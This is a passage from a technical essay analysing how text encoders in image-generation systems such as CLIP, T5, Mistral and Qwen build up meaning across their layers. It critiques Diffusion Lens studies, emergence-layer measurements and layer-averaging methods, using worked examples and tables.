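Sampling every fourth layer has the opposite effect, because it can hide intermediate steps but can't create them. If T5's image shows an unspecified animal at layer 8, the wrong mammal at layer 12 and the right species at layer 16, at least two layers must have changed the picture.

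### Nested questions

The three animal questions are nested, so their curves can't cross, and only the gaps between them could be informative. But an image model's defaults can also produce gaps.

For example, suppose that the image model draws a default picture for each of the same ten animals until that animal's abrupt change. Of these default pictures, 80% show some animal and 30% happen to show the right kind, but none shows the right species.

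| Layer | Right species | Right kind | Some animal | Right kind, among pictures without the right species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 84% | 30% |
| 12 | 40% | 58% | 88% | 30% |
| 16 | 60% | 72% | 92% | 30% |
| 20 | 80% | 86% | 96% | 30% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% | n/a |

The first three columns of percentages look like an encoder moving from "animal" to "mammal" to "dik-dik", although this imaginary encoder retrieves every animal in one step. The last column gives it away. If $S$ is the share of pictures with the right species and $K$ the share with the right kind, that column is

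$$\frac{K - S}{1 - S}.$$

If retrieval happens in one step and the defaults are fixed, this share stays the same at every layer. If retrieval is gradual, the wrong pictures should get closer to the right animal in later layers, and the share should rise. The published curves are enough for a rough estimate.

The calculation would have to treat mammals, birds, fish and the other kinds separately. If mammals tended to emerge last, more and more of the remaining wrong pictures would come from prompts about mammals, for which a default furry animal counts as the right kind. The share of wrong pictures showing the right kind would then rise even if retrieval happened in one step.

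The questions about celebrities have the same structure, except for the one about style. A recognisable picture of Steve Jobs will nearly always show a person of the right gender, but it could show him in the wrong clothes. Style doesn't have to appear before the face, so the gap between the style and face curves is better evidence than the gap between the curves for "a person" and "this person".

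### Keeping only the successful prompts

Keeping only prompts whose four last-layer pictures are all correct favours late peaks in two ways.

The filter can make accuracy appear to rise at the last layer by chance. Suppose nothing changes after layer 16, and every picture from then on has an independent 90% chance of being correct. About 66% of prompts would pass the filter. Because of the selection, their pictures would be 100% correct at the last layer but 90% correct at layers 16 and 20, a ten-point rise that the encoder did not cause. If 10% to 25% of prompts fail the filter, as Toker and colleagues report for most categories, the same calculation gives a false rise of roughly 3 to 7 points. That is far too small to explain why most correct pictures of unfamiliar animals come from the top layers.

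The filter also removes prompts whose best pictures come from earlier layers. For example, if seven of ten prompts first succeed at layer 20 and stay correct, while the other three succeed only from layer 8 to layer 16, then 30% of the pictures are correct at layer 12 and 70% at the last layer. The filter keeps only the seven prompts that are correct at the last layer, so these figures become 0% and 100%.

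This second effect matters mostly for simple prompts about coloured objects or relations, where about 80% of the failures had an earlier success. If 20% of prompts failed, the main curves would leave out early successes from 16% of all prompts. For animals and celebrities, such cases were too rare for the filter to have hidden many early peaks.

### How quickly hidden states approach their final form

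Researchers can also compare layers without generating images. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden states and the final output of Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It rose steeply within the first few layers and then levelled off, and the differences between tokens shrank with depth.

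They conclude that most of the change in meaning happens in a narrow band of early to middle layers. This would fit the early causal state that Basu and colleagues found in the same encoder and be evidence against gradual retrieval, at least in CLIP.

The evidence is thin, however, because the published graphs show only one prompt, "Planet Earth is visually defined by purple ocean and glowing continents", which is about a very familiar subject. Cosine similarity can also miss small but important differences. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If the first number represents something all hidden states share, and the second separates a dik-dik from a gerenuk, the two vectors stand for different animals despite their high similarity. A few changes in late layers could therefore determine the species while barely affecting the similarity.

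A better measure would remove what the two animals have in common. Let $h^l_{\text{dik-dik}}$ and $h^l_{\text{gerenuk}}$ be the hidden states of the last subject token after layer $l$ in two otherwise identical prompts, and let

$$d^l = h^l_{\text{dik-dik}} - h^l_{\text{gerenuk}}.$$

The similarity between $d^l$ and the final difference $d^L$ would show at which layer the encoder's distinction between the two animals gets close to its final form. Repeating this for many pairs, some familiar and some rare, would show whether the distinction takes more layers to form for rare animals.

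Won and colleagues' graph compares each token with its own final state, so every token must reach a similarity of 1 at the last layer. The differences between tokens in the graph therefore have to disappear by then, whatever the encoder does. This explains the shrinking differences more simply than Won and colleagues' interpretation, which is that early layers keep the words distinct while deeper layers converge on the meaning of the whole sentence. Comparing the tokens with one another at each layer would test that interpretation properly.

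Won and colleagues use early layers to make image models follow unusual prompts, such as "Knitted Mona Lisa" or "Octagon-shaped Earth". For the first part of the denoising process, they replace the encoder's output with

$$\tilde{c} = ln_f(h^L) + 0.2\,ln_f(h^1),$$

where $h^1$ is the output of the first layer. Once the layout of the picture begins to settle, they switch back to the normal output. On 504 such prompts, the average score for matching the prompt rose from 0.596 to 0.621 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.625 to 0.707 in Stable Diffusion 3. (A different model did the judging, so these scores aren't comparable with those for Mistral.)

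These gains suggest that an image model can use something from the first layer, probably the meanings of single words such as "knitted". The addition might instead help just by strengthening the text's influence. In Stable Diffusion 3, earlier layers worked better than later ones on these prompts, which is evidence against that explanation. Adding the first-layer states of an unrelated prompt would be a more direct control.

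Applying the final layer norm to the first layer's output reduced the distance between its distribution of values and the last layer's from 0.20 to 0.05 in a sample of 100 prompts. But this measure compares only how often each value occurs. Shuffling a vector's numbers wouldn't change the measure but would make the vector useless to the image model, so a close match doesn't mean the image model can use the layer's output.

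To explain why early layers help, Won and colleagues use a theorem called the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the prompt and $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

$$I(Y; h^1) \ge I(Y; h^L),$$

because the last layer's output depends on the prompt only through the first layer's. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the early layer contains more. If every prompt produces a different final table, the two sides are equal. The same theorem applies to the starting vectors, which would then have to be at least as informative as any layer, yet Mistral's starting vectors gave by far the worst pictures, even with an image model trained to read them. How well a layer works therefore depends largely on the form of its information.

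### Isolating what one part adds

The Diffusion Lens shows the running total after each layer. *Decoding Vision Transformers* introduced the Diffusion Steering Lens to show what a single attention head or MLP adds to that total, again for the image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2. The method has four steps.

1. Run the encoder on a photograph and on random noise, and save the output of every attention head and MLP in both runs.
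2. In the noise run, change the output of the chosen part from $x^*$ to $x^* + \alpha(x - x^*)$, where $x$ is its output for the photograph and $\alpha$ is 100.
3. Keep every later head and MLP at its output from the noise run.
4. Generate a picture from the result.

The third step stops later layers from responding to the change. Since the hidden state is a running sum, the final state is the noise run's final state plus $100(x - x^*)$. The pictures became stable once $\alpha$ was above about 10, probably because the added part then dominates the sum and normalisation removes most of the remaining difference in size.

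The ordinary Diffusion Lens, applied to single attention heads, mostly produced pictures that resembled each other but not the input. The steering version produced pictures that did resemble the input for some heads, including some in earlier layers. Removing those heads tended to change the encoder's output more, though not always.

In a second test, the researchers pasted an object such as a flower onto each photograph and removed the heads whose pictures showed the object. This moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph, much further than removing the same number of other heads at random. The experiments used only eight photographs, and the researchers warn that steering may alter the content and that the image model can introduce artifacts.

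A version for text encoders could compare "a photo of a dik-dik" with the same prompt with the animal's name replaced by noise. A researcher would amplify one layer's MLP output at every token, hold all later components at their outputs for the noised prompt, and generate a picture. If knowledge is localised, one or two MLPs should produce a dik-dik and the others should produce nothing relevant. If it is distributed, the pictures could show whether several layers each produce a faint dik-dik, or whether one layer produces a generic mammal and a later one produces the thin legs and long snout.

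The readability objection applies here too, so a meaningless picture from an early MLP wouldn't prove that the MLP contributes nothing. Switching the MLP off in an ordinary run would be a useful second test. If the image then showed some other antelope instead of a dik-dik, the MLP must help identify the species, even if no image model can read its output directly.

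## Whether the pattern holds for other text encoders

The contrast Toker and colleagues saw between CLIP and T5 is based on only two systems. The widest later use of the Diffusion Lens is in *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, where Wang and colleagues applied it to five systems: Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, PixArt, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image.

### Tracking an unwanted object

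In the simile study, Wang and his co-authors looked for objects that shouldn't be in the picture. A prompt about "bread as hard as stone" calls for hard bread, but an image generator may draw an actual stone. They chose 80 everyday objects that the object detector YOLO can recognise. Four language models wrote 9,108 similes about these objects, and the other three models judged each one. The 1,576 similes that passed every check became the prompts. The researchers then generated an image from each layer of each text encoder, using a single seed, and ran the detector on it. On 500 of the final images, the detector's results correlated at 0.83 with people's ratings of how clearly the object appeared.

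The experiment therefore measures when the model becomes able to draw a named object, which is different from factual recall. Drawing a horse or a potted plant takes no rare knowledge, and the detector can't identify an intermediate stage such as "some animal".

The researchers rescaled each emergence layer so that 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last:

$$e = \frac{\text{layer} - 1}{\text{total layers} - 1}.$$

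| Text encoder | System | Other text encoders in the system | Mean emergence layer | As a layer number | Share of layers showing the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 12 layers | FLUX.1-dev | T5 | 0.08 | 2 of 12 | 0.77 |
| CLIP, 32 layers | SD 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.08 | 3 or 4 of 32 | 0.67 |
| CLIP, 12 layers | SD 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.15 | 2 or 3 of 12 | 0.68 |
| T5, 24 layers | FLUX.1-dev and SD 3.5 Large | CLIP | 0.17 to 0.20 | 5 or 6 of 24 | Between 0.19 and 0.67 |
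| CLIP, 12 layers | Dreamlike | None | 0.37 | 5 of 12 | 0.35 |
| T5, 24 layers | PixArt | None | 0.54 | 13 or 14 of 24 | 0.31 |
| Language model, 28 layers | Qwen-Image | None | 0.68 | 19 of 28 | 0.19 |

These averages must leave out prompts for which the object never appeared. With FLUX's CLIP encoder, the object appeared for only 688 of the 1,576 prompts (44%), so the last column could not reach 0.77 if it included every prompt.

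In the table, objects emerge earlier with CLIP than with T5, both in systems with several encoders and in systems with one. This is consistent with the original contrast, but the gap between the two groups of systems is larger than the gap between the two encoders. For example, objects emerge earlier with T5 in FLUX than with CLIP in Dreamlike.

### One T5 encoder, two emergence layers

The most informative comparison is between PixArt and FLUX. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, PixArt uses a frozen T5 encoder, t5-v1_1-xxl. PixArt-alpha's own repository contains the same version, and Hugging Face lists it for FLUX too. Given the same prompt, the two encoders should produce the same hidden states at every layer, apart from small differences caused by padding and rounding. Yet the unwanted object emerges at about layer 13 in PixArt and layer 5 or 6 in FLUX.

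T5 has retrieved the same knowledge by layer 5 in both systems, so the difference between them must come from the image model or from FLUX's other encoder. CLIP gives a similar result. Dreamlike's 12-layer encoder is probably a version of the CLIP encoder in FLUX, and its emergence layer is also much later.

An emergence layer therefore depends on the whole system, including the image model. This weakens any comparison of layer numbers between DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which have different image models. Comparisons within one system, such as between a kangaroo and a dik-dik, are safer, although the image model may still be better at drawing one of the animals.

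### What the other encoder received

When a system has several text encoders, the result also depends on what the others receive while the lens replaces one encoder's output. If they receive the full prompt as usual, the object in the image can come from them instead. Wang and colleagues don't report what the other encoders received, but another of their experiments strongly suggests the answer.

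They tried to remove unwanted objects either by generating up to five new images with different seeds or by keeping the seed and using up to five successively earlier layers of one encoder. Dividing the final detection rate by the original rate gives the share of unwanted objects that remained after all five attempts.

| System and encoder | Survived five new seeds | Survived five earlier layers |
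|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike, CLIP | 42% | 30% |
| PixArt, T5 | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen-Image, language model | 40% | 42% |
| FLUX, T5 | 51% | 67% |
| FLUX, CLIP | 51% | 78% |
| SD 3.5, T5 | 52% | 66% |
| SD 3.5, 12-layer CLIP | 52% | 68% |
| SD 3.5, 32-layer CLIP | 52% | 69% |

Changing the layer removed the object about as often as changing the seed, or more often, in systems with one encoder, but less often in systems with several. The difference is clearest with the 12-layer CLIP encoder. Moving five steps back, to layer 7, preserved only 30% of the objects in Dreamlike, compared with 78% in FLUX. The simplest explanation is that the other encoders kept receiving the full prompt.

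FLUX also gives its CLIP encoder a minor role. According to MaxDiffusion's *FluxPipeline* documentation, CLIP supplies only a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt, while T5 processes the prompt for the image model. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) removed the pooled embedding from FLUX Kontext, a version of FLUX for editing images, and found no effect on the results. The score for how well the image matched the text was 29.3 with or without it. Editing instructions may be unfamiliar input for CLIP, as the paper points out, so the vector could matter more when FLUX generates a picture from scratch.

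The 0.08 figure for FLUX's CLIP encoder is probably very weak evidence about CLIP. If T5 supplies the object, the object will appear no matter which CLIP layer the lens uses, which would explain both the early emergence and the high share of layers.

The early emergence with T5 is harder to explain. In SD 3.5, the two CLIP encoders could supply the object even if T5's early layers are unreadable. In FLUX, only the pooled embedding could supply it, and that embedding may matter more when the T5 vectors are poor than when they are normal. Alternatively, FLUX's image model may be better than PixArt's at using early T5 layers, since it keeps processing the text rows as it makes the picture.

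Replacing all the encoders at once would remove the ambiguity. Won and colleagues did this in Stable Diffusion 3, which has two CLIP encoders and a T5-XXL. They joined the first-layer outputs of all three in the usual way and used only the result for the opening denoising steps. On prompts that gave landmarks an unusual material, the average prompt-matching score was 0.630, compared with 0.525 for the normal system. The remaining steps used the normal output, so this doesn't show that the first layers are enough. But the image model can evidently use something from them, and some of the early emergence in SD 3.5 may be real.

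Qwen-Image raises a different problem because its prompts sit inside a fixed template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues that the template's tokens come to carry meaning of their own. In a left-to-right language model, template tokens after the prompt can gather content from it. An object might therefore emerge late because the image model relies on template tokens that take many layers to gather that content, even if the object's own token carried the concept much earlier.

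### Objects that appear midway and vanish

For many prompts, the unwanted object appeared in an image from some layer but not in the final image. Given "The wind cut through the trees like knives", for example, Dreamlike drew knives from a middle layer but left them out of the final image. The object disappeared in this way for 522 of the 1,576 prompts in Dreamlike, 323 in Qwen-Image and 203 in PixArt. With the T5 encoders, it disappeared for 486 prompts in FLUX and 411 in SD 3.5. The FLUX count is more than twice that of PixArt, which uses the same T5.

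Won and colleagues propose that concepts missing from a final image are often present in the middle layers and then lost through "excessive abstraction". In a simile, though, the object used for comparison should not appear in the image. The knives may disappear because later layers encode them as only a comparison, which would be a more accurate representation of the sentence.

Chance must account for some of the cases too, since new seeds alone removed 58% of the unwanted objects in Dreamlike.

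The averages show the same instability between layers. If an object stayed in every image after its first appearance, PixArt's emergence layer would imply that it appeared in about 48% of layers, but the actual figure is 31%. The expected and actual figures are 66% and 35% for Dreamlike, and 35% and 19% for Qwen-Image. Because objects disappear and reappear between layers, the first detection depends partly on chance and will tend to come too early. A better measure would use several seeds and find the layer from which most images consistently show the object.

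### Comparing layers by training on them

The Mistral-7B experiment avoids the readability problem because each layer had its own image model. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the simile study, got their best single-layer result for Mistral from layer 15, but its score of 0.725 was below the 0.741 of T5-XXL's last layer.

Layer 15's advantage over the last layer looks real, although the comparison uses one training run per layer. Its smaller advantage over the second-to-last layer is doubtful, because the two tied at 0.783 when scored by an older automatic judge, CLIP-FlanT5. The last layer's CLIP-FlanT5 score is 0.767 in one table and 0.782 in another. The second figure appears to be a copying error, because its whole row matches a different model's row.

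T5's advantage was greatest on prompts that involve comparisons, such as making only the largest tomato red. On these, T5 scored 0.717, compared with 0.651 for Mistral's layer 15 and 0.556 for its last layer. The T5 encoder has 4.7 billion parameters and Mistral has 7 billion, so size can't explain T5's advantage.

The direction of attention might affect whether the pattern holds. Mistral's attention runs only from left to right, so a condition that comes later in the sentence can't affect the token for a tomato. *DiT-Air* tested the effect of direction by training two versions of a CLIP text encoder, one with left-to-right attention and one with bidirectional attention. The two versions did about equally well at classifying and retrieving images, but the bidirectional one gave better pictures and a closer match to the prompt.

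### Why averaging the layers helps

Wang and colleagues got their best results by combining all the layers. They normalised each layer's hidden states and took the average:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{LayerNorm}(h^i),$$

where $h^i$ is the table of hidden states after layer $i$ and $N$ is the number of layers. The image model trains on $c$ in place of the last layer's output.

| Score for matching the prompt | Last layer | Plain average | Normalised average |
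|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| bge-Gemma2, a language model retrained to represent whole texts | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.789 |
| T5-XXL | 0.741 | not reported | 0.747 |

Normalising helps because hidden states tend to grow with depth in these language models. If the numbers at layer 30 are ten times as large as those at layer 5, a plain average gives layer 30 ten times the influence. Dividing each layer by its own size gives all layers equal influence. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as implicitly weighting each layer by the inverse of its size.

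Wang and his co-authors think averaging works because each layer captures different aspects of the text. There is a simpler possibility. A hidden state is a running sum, so an early layer's contribution is also present in every later layer. If $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, the plain average works out as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^i = h^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{N-k+1}{N}\,u_k.$$

In a 32-layer model, averaging the layers' outputs keeps the first layer's addition at full strength, the middle layers' additions at about half, and the last layer's at one thirty-second. Averaging therefore mostly weakens what the late layers add. This could help just by reducing something harmful in those additions, even if no layer holds anything distinctive.

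The plain average of Mistral's layers scored 0.731, almost the same as layer 15 alone, which fits this explanation. The normalised average scored clearly higher than both, either because the layers complement one another or because the tests missed a single layer that would have done as well. Training on an average of only the first 20 layers would help decide between these two possibilities.

### Learning the weights

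Li and colleagues went further and let training choose how much each layer counts:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,\text{LayerNorm}(h^i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(w_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j)}.$$

The numbers $w_i$ train together with the image model, and the formula for $\alpha_i$ makes the weights positive and sum to 1. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the encoder, equal weights scored 76.17 on a test of how well pictures match their prompts, and weights that kept changing throughout training scored 75.94. The best result, 77.01, came from learning the weights for the first 96,000 steps and freezing them for the remaining 48,000.

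The changing weights had not settled after 200,000 steps. Those for layers 5 to 8 rose and then fell, and the weight for the second-to-last layer was still rising. Li and colleagues suggest that an image model learns the overall layout of pictures before their fine details, and that these stages need different information from the text. If so, the most useful layer depends on both the encoder and how far the image model has progressed in training.

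Their results also complicate the finding that averaging hardly helps T5. They built a text-only test, TED-6K, with 6,641 items. Each item has a long caption and four statements, only one of which agrees with the caption. A small trained network compresses an encoder's vectors into one vector per text, and the statement whose vector is closest to the caption's is taken as the answer. Guessing would score 25%.

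| Score on TED-6K (%) | Last layer | Last but one | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5 | 44.60 | 46.89 | 51.41 |
| AltCLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP | 47.15 | 46.59 | 51.86 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 53.62 | 53.00 | 55.77 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 54.75 | 55.22 | 55.93 |

Here the encoders that don't generate text gained more from averaging than the language models did. If averaging helped only by offsetting next-word prediction, we would expect the language models to gain more.

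Part of the gain may come from the small network. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a mean over the tokens, UMT5's last layer scored 50.64, nearly as high as the normalised average of its layers. The last layer evidently held information that the network didn't extract. Li and colleagues didn't train an image model on UMT5's averaged layers, so the small gain for T5-XXL is more direct evidence about pictures. For CLIP, *DiT-Air* found no significant gain from joining several layers of its bidirectional encoder, and concluded that one middle-to-late layer was enough.

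### Useful middle layers and gradual retrieval

An image model trained on Mistral's last layer doesn't do best, although it should if every layer added knowledge and nothing were lost. But the decline in the late layers is compatible with gradual retrieval in earlier ones if the late layers specialise in predicting the next word, as Wang and colleagues believe.

Language models further trained to represent whole texts offer a rough test of whether next-word prediction makes the last layer less useful. If it does, the further training should improve that layer, and averaging across layers should help less.

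| Original model and retrained version | Last layer | Gain from normalised averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.675 | 0.094 |
| sfr-Mistral | 0.710 | 0.040 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.710 | 0.043 |
| bge-Gemma2 | 0.737 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.683 | 0.057 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 0.482 | 0.172 |

Only the Mistral pair behaved as predicted. In the Gemma2 pair, the last layer improved but the gain from averaging didn't shrink, and in the Qwen2 pair the last layer became much worse. The test is hard to interpret because these models are trained to produce one vector per text, which Wang and colleagues suspect can make the vectors for individual tokens less meaningful. Next-word prediction probably explains some of the decline in Mistral's last layers, but it hasn't been isolated as the cause.

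The large rise from Mistral's starting vectors to layer 15 is more relevant to retrieval. The first half of the model adds a lot of information that an image model can't easily work out from the separate tokens. But no layers in between were tested, so the rise might happen in one layer or gradually over all fifteen. It might also come mostly from combining words, which the prompts tested more than factual knowledge.

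Researchers could test this directly by training a reader on each layer of T5 and testing it on rare animals. Doing this with image models would take a great deal of compute, but Li and colleagues' method needs far less. In their setup, training an image model to evaluate an encoder took about 50 hours, while a TED-6K evaluation took about four minutes. New test items could pair "a photo of a dik-dik" with one true statement, such as "a small antelope", and several false ones, some naming the wrong kind of animal and others the wrong mammal. As with a trained translator between layers, the reader's training captions would have to leave out the test animals. If T5 retrieves knowledge from general to specific, the reader should reject the wrong kinds of animal at earlier layers than the wrong mammals.
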